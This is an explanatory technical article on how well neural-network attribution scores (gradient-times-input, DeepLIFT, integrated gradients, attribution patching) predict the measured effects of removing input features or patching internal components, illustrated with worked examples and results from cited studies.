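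To check that cancellation caused the errors, they divided the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. In the example, this ratio is 10. In Pythia-12B, on the prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, the median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. For the three neurons whose rankings GradDrop corrected most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a 23% error in the indirect estimate would be enough to reduce the first neuron's estimated total effect to zero, and a 9% error would be enough for the second.

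The third neuron had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled. Two indirect paths may have opposed each other, which GradDrop can also correct, but we can't confirm this from the ratio. The evidence for the proposed mechanism therefore comes from two neurons on one prompt pair. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, GradDrop helped less. They found that this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so a component whose estimate is close to zero on one pair may still get a large estimate on others.

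### Redundant attention positions

Cancellation can also occur inside a softmax, where even an exact single intervention may show no effect. Edin and colleagues use the example of an attention head with three positions. Its attention weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and its values, the information the head copies from each position, are [1, 1, 0], so its output is 0.5·1 + 0.5·1 + 0·0 = 1.

Removing the first attention score, the number that enters the softmax for that position, shifts all the weight to the second position and leaves the output at 1. Removing only the second score has no effect on the output either. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Single removals understate importance here because the structure is that of an OR gate, whereas the minimum function is closer to an AND gate, where removing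 any one input eliminates the whole output.

The gradient with respect to an attention score vanishes for the same reason. Write aj for the score at position j, sj for its weight after the softmax, and gj for the derivative of the output z with respect to sj. Raising one score increases its own weight and decreases every other weight:

∂sj/∂aj = sj·(1 − sj), and ∂sk/∂aj = −sj·sk for k ≠ j.

The chain rule adds up the effects through all the weights:

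∂z/∂aj = sj·[ (1 − sj)·gj − Σk≠j sk·gk ].

Because the weights sum to one, 1 − sj equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting that sum gives

∂z/∂aj = sj · Σk≠j sk·(gj − gk).

This is the previous section's formula for saturated attention, but here the largest weight is only 0.5. For the first position, the sum is 0.5·(1 − 1) + 0·(1 − 0) = 0. Raising the first score would move weight from the second position to the first, and since both have the value 1, the gain and the loss cancel. The derivatives with respect to the two weights themselves are both 1, so the gradient becomes zero only when the backward pass goes through the softmax.

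In practice the third weight is small but not zero. With weights of [0.49, 0.49, 0.02], the gradient for the first score is 0.49·0.02 = 0.0098. Removing that score lowers the output from 0.98 to about 0.96, while removing the first two together lowers it to 0. The joint effect is about 25 times the sum of the two single effects. Edin and colleagues prove that if every position with a weight above some threshold contributes equally, the gradient for such a position's score is at most the product of the threshold, the position's own weight, and the summed differences between its contribution and those of the remaining positions.

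The accuracy of attribution patching depends on which component the experimenter patches. A key affects only its own position's score. In the original example, patching the first key to lower its score leaves the output at 1, so an estimate of zero is correct for that patch and misses only the joint effect. A query affects all the scores. If the corrupted query moves the head's attention to the third position, the output falls from 1 to 0, but attribution patching still estimates no effect because the gradient vanishes for all three scores. Recomputing the softmax, as in Kramár and colleagues' correction, gives the right effect for both the query patch and the single-key patch. Patching the values doesn't cause this problem. Setting the first value to zero lowers the output by 0.5, and gradient-times-activation also gives 0.5.

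Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in several language models. They took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by gj·sj, and kept the cases in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the g values at those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The researchers chose these thresholds only to collect examples, so the counts show that the pattern is widespread but not what share of important attention scores it affects.

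Edin and colleagues argue that an attribution method should estimate the joint effect when an intervention would alter several interacting scores at once, and the single effect otherwise. For example, changing a word early in the prompt could alter both keys. In a deep model, there are too many possible routes from that word to later attention scores to trace, so their method assumes that all the interacting scores change. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong for some inputs, models and interventions.

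### Adding scores over dimensions, tokens and prompts

Researchers usually combine many attribution scores into one number per component, so positive and negative scores can cancel even if each is accurate. For an attention head, attribution patching adds up one product for each dimension of the head's output. If two products are +2.0 and −1.9, the estimate is 0.1. This is correct for a patch that replaces the whole output, because the two changes offset each other in the metric. Adding absolute values would give 3.9, which no such patch would produce. But as with direct and indirect paths, a small error in either product can make the estimate negative.

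*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes summing each head's signed scores over token positions as well as over the head's dimensions. This sum estimates the effect of patching the head at every position at once. It can be close to zero for a head that strongly supports the answer at one position and opposes it at another.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this cancellation matters for GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object. They ranked the connections between components once by summing absolute scores over positions and examples, and again by summing signed scores over positions, then taking the absolute value for each example. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Rankings made by the same procedure on different subsets of the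 data differed by only 3.9%, so the choice of examples explains little of the gap. For the top 10% of connections, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

Summing absolute values avoids this cancellation but favours connections with small effects at many positions. Suppose one connection scores +6 and −5 at two positions and zero elsewhere, while another scores +1 at each of 12 positions. The signed sums are 1 and 12, the absolute sums are 11 and 12, and the largest absolute scores are 6 and 1. Only the largest absolute score ranks the first connection higher. Haklay and colleagues found that ranking by this score instead of the absolute sum changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% in the control. Both experiments compare estimates with other estimates, so they show that the aggregation method affects the ranking but not which ranking is closest to the measured effects. Haklay and colleagues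 propose keeping a separate score for each position.

Averaging over prompts adds another place to take the absolute value. Suppose a component scores +3 and −2 at two positions on one prompt, and −1 and −1 on another. If we sum over positions and then average over prompts, its final score is 3.5 when we take absolute values before summing and 0.5 when we take the absolute value after averaging, a sevenfold difference.

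| Order of steps | Final score |
|---|---|
| Sum over positions, average over prompts, take the absolute value | 0.5 |
| Sum over positions, take the absolute value, average over prompts | 1.5 |
| Take the absolute value of each score, sum over positions, average over prompts | 3.5 |

The first number estimates the size of the average effect of patching the component everywhere. The second estimates the average size of that effect, ignoring its direction on each prompt. The third adds up the sizes of the effects of patching each position separately, so it doesn't correspond to any single patch. Researchers face a similar choice when they turn scores for connections into scores for components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes summing the absolute scores of all the connections attached to a component.

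Kramár and colleagues average absolute values because measured effects often change sign from one prompt to another. They quantify this with a cancellation ratio:

1 − | Σ I | / Σ | I |,

where I is the effect on one prompt pair. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In the example, the summed scores are +1 and −2, which would give a ratio of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Kramár and colleagues didn't measure how many false negatives a signed average would have caused.

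Taking absolute values before averaging also prevents random errors from canceling out. A component with no effect, whose estimates are +0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the rest, gets a signed average of zero but an absolute average of 0.1. Absolute values also erase the difference between components that support an answer and components that oppose it. Edin and colleagues use two evaluation measures for language-model components, one that keeps the signs of the scores and one that discards them. A method that gets sizes right but signs wrong can therefore do much better on the measure that discards signs.

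## How well do the scores predict what happens when input features are removed?

Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, also ran the first removal test of it. They trained a convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then used each method's scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences. They erased at most 157 pixels, 20% of the image, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the new digit.

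Over 1,000 test images, removing the pixels selected by DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the log-odds more than removing those selected by the other backward-pass methods. Using Rescale instead on various layers made the results worse. Gradient-times-input did about as well as integrated gradients, which Shrikumar and colleagues took as a sign that saturation and threshold errors are uncommon on these images. If so, RevealCancel's advantage probably comes from treating positive and negative inputs separately.

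This is a fair test of joint removal, because the erased pixels turn black like the background and an 8 with some strokes missing can look like a real 3. But it uses only the ranking of the pixels and the sign of each difference, so it doesn't check whether a pixel with a score of 2 has twice the effect of a pixel with a score of 1.

The second test, the simulated-DNA experiment from the previous section, did not remove any input features. Equal numbers of the 200-letter sequences contained only the GATA1 motif, only the TAL1 motif, both or neither, with up to three copies of each inserted motif. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting both together. For each sequence, the researchers took the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the scores within each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 a high score on the TAL1 task and on the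 task that requires both motifs, but a low score on the GATA1 task.

On the task requiring both the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes missed strong TAL1 matches. RevealCancel and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not. But guided backpropagation also gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task, where TAL1 is irrelevant, so counting only misses would overstate its accuracy.

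Gradient-times-input scores also jumped once a match reached a certain strength, then hardly distinguished strong matches from very strong ones. As a result, the method could give a high score to a chance near-match such as CAGTTG, where the real motif has CAGATG. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute this to the threshold error described earlier.

### One feature or many

Ancona and colleagues designed a test that separates accuracy on small removals from accuracy on large ones. A method satisfies their property, sensitivity-n, if the scores of any n features sum to the drop in output when those n features are set to zero together:

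The scores exactly predict the effect of removing n features if, for every set S of n features, the scores Rᵢ of the features in S sum to f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to 0).

With n = 1, sensitivity-n requires each score to equal the effect of removing that feature alone. With n equal to the total number of features, it becomes summation-to-delta. A method usually can't satisfy both. In the running example, gradient-times-input scores of (3, 6) pass for n = 1 and fail for n = 2, while DeepLIFT's (2, 4) do the reverse. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, and then they all give the same scores.

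Since exact agreement is impossible in general, they measured correlation. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, removed each set, and correlated the drop in output with the sum of those features' scores. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset, with n ranging from one feature to about 80% of them. The models included digit classifiers with four kinds of nonlinear unit, a small classifier for colour photographs, the larger Inception-v3, and two classifiers of film reviews. They tested gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, but not RevealCancel.

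Removing one feature at a time and using the measured drops as scores worked best for small sets, as it must when the set is a single feature. The correlation between these scores and the measured effect of removing a set fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the effect of removing many features together. In one digit classifier with tanh units, gradient-times-input came closer to the single-removal scores than the other gradient-based methods did, which suggests that the slope at the actual input was close to the average slope between that input and zero.

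A digit classifier with sigmoid units shows the same trade-off on a single image of a zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but removing pixels one at a time did not. Replacing pixels with zeros in order of their scores changed the output faster at first with the single-removal ranking, but after about 20 pixels the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. Which ranking is better depends on how many pixels the user intends to remove.

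Results also depended on the model. The simpler film-review classifier was so shallow that each word contributed almost independently, and every method did well at nearly every n. In Inception-v3, the largest and most realistic network tested, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a removal would raise or lower the output, which is a serious weakness for a signed score.

Scores can correlate highly with measured effects and still have the wrong size or sign. The correlation doesn't change if every score is too small by the same factor, as in the running example, where DeepLIFT's scores are two thirds of the single effects, or if every score is off by the same amount. Suppose removing three features separately lowers the output by 1, 2 and 3, and a method scores them −2, −1 and 0. The correlation is perfect, but no score has the right sign. Anyone who needs the sign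 or size of an effect has to compare the scores' signs or sizes with the measured ones directly.

### Scores that ignore later layers

An attribution score can't reliably predict the effect of removing input features if it doesn't depend on the whole network. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf examined a wide range of methods that replace the gradient with other backward rules, and found that all of them except DeepLIFT produced maps that didn't depend on the parameters of later layers. Such a map can look sensible because it follows the edges and shapes that early layers detect, yet contain almost no information about why the network chose one class over another.

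The cause lies in how the rules multiply matrices. Many of them pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Take a layer that sends two units' relevance (a, b) back as (2a + b, a + 2b), and start once from (1, 0), for one class, and once from (0, 1), for another:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
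|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) |

After three layers, the results for the two classes have nearly the same proportions, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, so the earlier layers receive almost the same pattern for both.

If the layer subtracts instead, sending (a, b) back as (2a − b, 2b − a), the results after three layers are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which point in almost opposite directions. DeepLIFT's Linear rule and the ordinary chain rule used by gradient-times-input both keep negative weights, so the argument for positive matrices doesn't apply to either method. Both therefore avoid a failure that affects several competing methods. But dependence on every layer is only a minimum requirement, and methods that meet it still make errors from saturation and cancellation.

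### Changing single letters of DNA

Genomics has a natural removal test called in-silico mutagenesis, in which a researcher changes one letter of a sequence and runs the model again. A 200-letter sequence has 600 such changes, since each letter can become any of the other three, and each change needs its own forward pass. The altered sequence is still ordinary DNA, so it's less likely to distort the model's output than a photograph with a block of pixels blanked out.

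Gradient-times-input has an exact relation to the gradient's own estimate of these mutations. Let gA, gC, gG and gT be the derivatives of the output with respect to the four input numbers at one position. Changing an A to a C lowers the first number from 1 to 0 and raises the second from 0 to 1, so the estimated effect is gC − gA. With background frequencies p as the reference, the scores at a position that holds an A add up to

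gA − Σb pb·gb = −Σb pb·(gb − gA).

The right side is the average estimated drop in output when a letter drawn at random from the background replaces the A. Suppose the derivatives for A, C, G and T are 2, 0, −1 and 1, and their background frequencies are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, as in the simulated DNA. The estimated effects of changing A to C, G and T are −2, −3 and −1. Their weighted sum is −0.4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −1.3, an average drop of 1.3. The position's score is also 1.3, the derivative for A minus the weighted average derivative (2 − 0.7). A comparison with mutagenesis therefore tests only whether the model's output stays close to linear as a single letter changes.

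DeepLIFT has no such simple relation, because its multipliers depend on how every unit responds to the difference between the whole sequence and the whole reference. Using the mutated sequence as the reference would make the scores at the changed position sum exactly to the measured effect, but this requires a forward pass on the mutated sequence, which already gives the effect.

Tests that alter one input at a time, such as mutagenesis, understate the importance of redundant features, such as two copies of a motif when either is enough. Disagreement with mutagenesis therefore doesn't always mean that DeepLIFT is wrong. In the simulation by Shrikumar and colleagues, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel divided the relevance of TAL1 among its copies when a sequence contained several. Each copy then gets a positive score even if no single mutation in it changes the output. A fair comparison would also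 mutate all the copies together.

### Networks with known mechanisms

When a score for a trained network disagrees with a researcher's expectation, the score may be wrong or the network may be using a feature nobody expected. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. These networks represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and pass information between neighbouring atoms. Each network detects one chemical motif, and all 14 made no errors in tests on millions of molecules from the PubChem database. The researchers therefore know which atoms each network relies on.

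The AUROC measured how well each method ranked the motif's atoms above the others. It is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and an uninformative one gives 0.5. Each network had two versions that made the same decisions but combined the atoms' evidence differently in the last step.

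| Method | Mean AUROC, version with a maximum | Mean AUROC, version with a product |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

In the first version, the network outputs the largest of the atoms' final values. The gradient flows back only through the atom with that value, so if a molecule contains several copies of the motif, gradient-times-input finds one and misses the rest. This version's lowest AUROC for any motif was 0.870.

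The second version computes

ReLU( 1 − Πi ReLU(1 − pi) ),

where pi is positive if atom i has all the activations that signal the motif. When the motif is present, at least one pi is 1 or more, so its inner ReLU is at or below zero, the product is zero and the output is 1. Software treats the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero as zero, so no gradient passes through that atom. The derivatives for all the other atoms contain the same zero factor. Gradient-times-input therefore gives every atom a score of zero, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5 for all 14 motifs.

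These zero scores are wrong even when only one atom is removed. If the molecule has a single copy of the motif, removing a required atom changes the network's output from 1 to 0. Removal is also well defined here, because setting an atom's features to zero affects the calculation in the same way as deleting the atom.

Matuszek and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would pass relevance back through the saturated inner unit, because the unit's input and output both fall from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1. But these networks multiply activations in several places, and the 2017 rules don't cover products, so we can't determine how DeepLIFT would do on the benchmark without choosing a product rule.

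Integrated gradients did well but not perfectly. In one of the networks, a carbon outside the motif received more relevance than some of the motif's atoms, although changing that carbon's features never changed the output. It received relevance because it affected internal activations partway along the path, where the output was still changing. The researchers then built another network, for a different motif, that made the same decisions but passed redundant information between neighbouring atoms. The mean AUROC for integrated gradients was still 0.97, but only 7.6% of the molecules had perfect rankings, so small errors were frequent despite the high average.

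The benchmark shows that gradient-times-input can get a nearly perfect score on one network and a useless score on another that makes the same decisions. It doesn't show how often trained networks resemble the second one, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using it to rank methods. They also summed absolute values over each atom's features, so the results can't show whether the signs are correct.

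### Average effects in forecasting models

In recent work, attributions have matched the effects of interventions most closely on time series. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict the next values of several simulated variables from their past values. They then changed each past value by one standard deviation and compared the average effect on the predictions with that value's average attribution. They report that the two were highly correlated, more so for linear processes than for nonlinear ones.

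Their attribution method was a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, not plain gradient-times-input or DeepLIFT. It multiplies the input by a modified gradient, with special backward rules for attention and normalization. Earlier evidence on transformers showed that such changes can make a large difference, so the result may not hold for the unmodified gradient.

Part of the agreement also follows from arithmetic. Suppose the model has learned a linear function that gives weight w to a normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising the input by one standard deviation changes the prediction by w. The average absolute value of gradient-times-input is about 0.80|w|, because the average absolute value of the input is about 0.80. Across such inputs, the average attributions are about 0.80 times the size of the intervention effects, so the two correlate perfectly.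 The nonlinear case is therefore more informative, and the agreement there was weaker.

Averaging also makes the task easier. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which variables influence which others across a whole dataset, so they averaged absolute attributions over many samples. Errors on individual samples can offset each other in this average, and taking absolute values removes any errors in sign. The study supports using a modified gradient to find inputs that are influential overall, but it doesn't establish that an input's score on a single sample predicts the effect of changing that input.

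### What removal and retraining measure

Most of these tests judge scores against the change in output after a removal, but part of that change may come from the altered input being unlike the training data. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite work showing that it is possible to search directly for the removal order that changes the prediction most. That order scores very well on a removal test, even though it isn't designed to explain how the model treats ordinary inputs.

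The objection that blacking out pixels produces strange images applies when a researcher takes the change in output as evidence of what the network relied on in the original image. If the aim is only to predict what this network will output when certain pixels turn black, the measured change is the right answer by definition.

A test can also be unfair if it replaces pixels with a value other than the reference used to score them. For example, if the scores compare pixels with black but the test replaces them with grey or with the output of an image generator, the test measures the effect of a different change from the one scored. Cai and colleagues warn that this mismatch can bias the evaluation.

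Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher removes the highest-scoring features from every image in the dataset, retrains the model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Images with missing pixels are then no longer unlike the model's training data. A large fall in accuracy is taken as a sign that the scoring method found the important features. Many popular methods did no better than choosing features at random.

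However, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures the information left in the data, not the effect of a feature on the original model. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first feature all the credit. After that feature is removed, the retrained model can learn to use the second instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR counts the correct attribution as a failure.

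#### Features with negative scores

Cai and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes features from the highest score downwards, so the most negative ones stay in the image. These features can still be informative, because a negative score may be evidence for another class that shares the feature with the correct one. Suppose thin lines against the sky appear in photographs of both kites and parachutes, but the model associates them more strongly with parachutes. In a photograph of a kite, the lines may then get negative scores for "kite". ROAR leaves them in place, and the retrained model can use them to recognize kites.

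A feature can even raise the logit of the correct class and still have a negative effect on its probability. Suppose two classes start with equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.5. A feature that adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logit for "parachute" lowers the probability of "kite" to

e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27.

More generally, Cai and colleagues show that this happens if the feature's contribution ξy to the correct logit is positive but

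exp(ξy) < E[ exp(ξy*) ],

where the right side averages over the other classes y*, weighted by their probabilities. The negative score is correct as a statement about the probability, so its presence on the object itself doesn't prove that the attribution method failed.

One remedy is to remove features in order of the absolute size of their scores. Another is to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain, in which case a good method should preserve accuracy. In an illustration with integrated gradients, each procedure removed 90% of the features. Keeping the top features gave an accuracy more than 20% higher than removing features in ROAR's order. Removing by absolute size gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal. The same attributions therefore look good or poor depending on how the test treats negative scores.

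The reversed test suits redundant features better because it measures whether the selected features are enough, not whether they are the only useful ones. To stay closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues also propose fine-tuning only its last layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the training time, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. This method still measures accuracy over a dataset, so it can't verify the size of an individual score. ROAR results for gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT, which both produce signed scores, would have the same limitation.

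### An impossibility result

Better tests can't remove every limit on what we can learn from the scores. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, PNAS, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This includes inferring how the output responds to changes near the input and whether the model depends on a spurious feature.

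A small addition to the running example shows how this can happen. Let

b(x1) = x1 − 2·ReLU(x1 − ½).

The function b(x1) rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x1 = 1. Adding 4·b(x1) to the network leaves the output unchanged at the input (1, 1), at the reference (0, 0), and when x1 alone is removed, but it reverses the slope at the input.

| Quantity for x1 | Original network | With 4·b(x1) added |
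|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when x1 is set to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Slope at the input | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 3 | −1 |

The added part depends only on x1 and contributes nothing to the difference in output, so any complete and linear method must give it a score of zero. The score for x1 stays at 2 and doesn't indicate whether a small increase in x1 would raise or lower the output.

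As stated, the theorem doesn't cover DeepLIFT, because DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. But when two networks run side by side and their outputs are summed, their DeepLIFT scores are summed too. The example relies only on that property and summation-to-delta, so DeepLIFT has the same limitation for questions about small changes.

Gradient-times-input isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and in this example it gives the correct slope. But it depends only on the function's value and slope near the input, so changes to the function elsewhere don't affect it. Adding 12·ReLU(½ − x1) to the original network changes neither the output nor the slope near (1, 1), so the score for x1 remains 3, but the output at (0, 1) rises from 3 to 9. Removing x1 now raises the output by 3, although the score predicts a fall of 3. DeepLIFT's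 score changes from 2 to −4, which has the right sign.

The theorem describes what can happen in some network of a rich class, but not how often it happens in trained networks. The limit had little practical effect on the nearly linear film-review classifier, where every method gave almost the same accurate scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely first, because running the model repeatedly on inputs with the relevant changes can then answer it better than a more complex attribution method.

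## How well do the scores predict the effect of changing a network's internal components?

Researchers usually score a network's internal components to find the few that produce a behaviour, which only requires the ranking to be right. To estimate how much a component contributes, they also need scores of the right size, and to predict whether switching it off will weaken or strengthen the behaviour, they need the right sign. A method can get one of these right and another wrong, and the results also depend on whether the test changes components one at a time or together.

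### Filters and neurons

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared gradient-times-activation with conductance, their version of integrated gradients for hidden units. Along the same straight path, conductance multiplies each small change in a unit's activation y by the derivative of the output with respect to y, and adds up the products:

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα.

The conductances of all the units in a layer sum to the output's difference from its reference value.

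Dhamdhere and colleagues tested both scores on filters, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at every position of the input. They used the image classifier GoogLeNet, with 5,484 filters, and a sentiment classifier with 256. For 100 photographs and 100 review sentences, they switched filters off one by one and correlated the change in output with the scores. In GoogLeNet they did this only for the ten highest-scoring filters per image.

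| Score | Correlation in GoogLeNet | Correlation in the sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this test artificially favours gradient-times-activation. Switching off one filter while the others keep their actual values is much like taking a discrete gradient at the actual input. Conductance measures something different, because it averages over a path on which all the filters change together. Similarly, in the running example, gradient-times-input matched the single removals and integrated gradients matched the total.

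The ranking of the two methods changed when the researchers used the scores to select filters for a new classifier that had to distinguish five kinds of object. Averaged over four such tasks, classifiers with five filters reached 69% accuracy using filters selected by conductance and 57% using those selected by gradient-times-activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. However, this task measures how informative the filters are, not the effect of changing them in the original network.

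They also removed several filters together. Removing 3.7 filters on average was enough to change GoogLeNet's prediction, but removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images. They give no corresponding figure for gradient-times-activation, so it's unclear whether it would keep its advantage when filters are removed together.

#### A test of DeepLIFT

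At least one paper has tested DeepLIFT directly in this way. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the handwritten-digit classifier from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, with a black image as the reference. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the reference and set them to their reference values at the same time. They then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The output was the top class's logit minus the average logit.

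| Method | Mean absolute error, first layer | Mean absolute error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in every layer | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 |

RevealCancel's error was 8% lower than the plain gradient's in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. The other three methods were about as accurate as one another, so averaging the slopes made little difference in this network. The improvement came from treating positive and negative contributions separately, which probably also explains RevealCancel's advantage in the DeepLIFT experiments that erased pixels from the same kind of image.

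These figures are absolute errors, so they are better for comparing the methods than for judging how accurate each one is, which depends on the size of the effects. Shrikumar and colleagues also caution that the plain gradient may not do as well elsewhere, because saturation can make it fail. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, compared with 14 for the gradient and 564 for conductance, although more efficient batching would have made conductance faster. The test covers one small image classifier, and the language-model experiments below use gradient estimates and their variants instead of DeepLIFT.

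### Why a weak correlation can still find a circuit

Researchers often search language models for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compares attribution patching with activation patching for the connections of a small four-layer transformer that completes Python docstrings. A linear fit to the attribution patching estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by activation patching (R² = 0.27).

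The same estimates were good at recovering circuits. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections the model uses for three tasks, including the docstring task. Sorting the connections by the absolute value of the estimate recovered these circuits better than Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) on two of the three. This is surprising at first because ACDC prunes connections using activation patching itself, which attribution patching only approximates.

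A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose three connections have measured effects of 0.5, 1 and 2 but estimates of 2, 1 and 0.5, and another 97 connections have effects and estimates of zero. The R² is about 0.31 and the estimates reverse the order of the three connections, but those three still rank above the other 97, which is all that recovering a circuit requires.

A method can also agree with the human-made circuits without predicting the effects measured by patching, and the paper acknowledges that these circuits are imperfect. On the docstring task, using ACDC to prune the subnetwork selected by attribution patching gave better results than attribution patching alone.

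The best-fitting line for the docstring scores had a slope of 0.531. The paper concludes from this that attribution patching roughly doubles the true effects, but the slope alone doesn't support that. In the example above, the estimates and effects have the same average, yet the slope is 0.56 because the points are scattered. If the published line is an ordinary least-squares fit, a slope of 0.531 with an R² of 0.27 implies that the estimates and measured effects had almost the same spread, since 0.531/√0.27 is about 1.02.

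The evidence of overestimation is better for a few individual connections. As each connection's activation was moved gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the slope at the clean end overstated the full change. In the most extreme case, corrupting the connection slightly improved the model's performance. Attribution patching gave the right sign but overestimated the improvement.

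The choice of metric can also make every estimate useless. The KL divergence, which was recommended for ACDC, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero on the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Attribution patching then scores every connection zero, even those whose patches have large effects. Researchers have avoided this by using task-specific metrics, such as a difference between logits.

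### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either single neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, counted separately at each position in the prompt. The researchers patched each component individually and ranked the components by the absolute size of the resulting change in the log probability of the correct next token.

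They judged each method by how many forward passes a researcher would need to find the K components with the largest effects. The researcher first computes the estimates, then patches components in descending order of estimated size until all K have been found. If the estimates were perfect, the patching would take K passes. Suppose instead that nine of the ten most important components have estimated ranks 1 to 9, and the tenth has rank 500. The researcher would then need 500 patched passes to find all ten, even though the first 9 passes would find nine of them.

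Because of this procedure, Kramár and colleagues worry more about false negatives than false positives. A false positive takes one forward pass to rule out, since patching the component shows that it has little effect. But the researcher will miss a false negative unless they keep patching far down the list, which takes the many forward passes that attribution patching was supposed to avoid.

Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, including patching components in random order, patching them in blocks, and estimating their effects from random subsets. The query-key fix further reduced the number of passes. GradDrop found some components that the other corrections missed, but it required extra backward passes at the start. When Kramár and colleagues relaxed the target to 90% of the top components, the remaining false negatives were a small minority.

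These results came partly from carefully matched prompts, such as the one that replaces Barcelona with Beijing. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages of ordinary text. Kramár and colleagues point out that the test does not measure whether the estimated sizes are accurate. It also uses absolute values, so it does not check the signs.

#### Bounding what the estimates missed

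A researcher who has checked the highest-ranked components may want to know how large an effect could remain among the rest. Kramár and colleagues answer this by patching random subsets. They include each component in a subset with probability p, patch the whole subset at once, and record the effect. After many subsets, the estimate for component n is

Î(n) = (average effect of subsets containing n) − (average effect of subsets without n).

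The other components appear about equally often in both groups, so their contributions cancel on average. One set of forward passes therefore gives an estimate for every component.

For each unverified component, Welch's t-test then gives an upper bound on the effect size at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the average effect is 2.05 with a component and 2.00 without it, and the standard error of the difference is 0.03. With many samples, the 99% upper bound is about 0.05 + 2.33 · 0.03 = 0.12. The bound for the whole group is the largest of the individual bounds.

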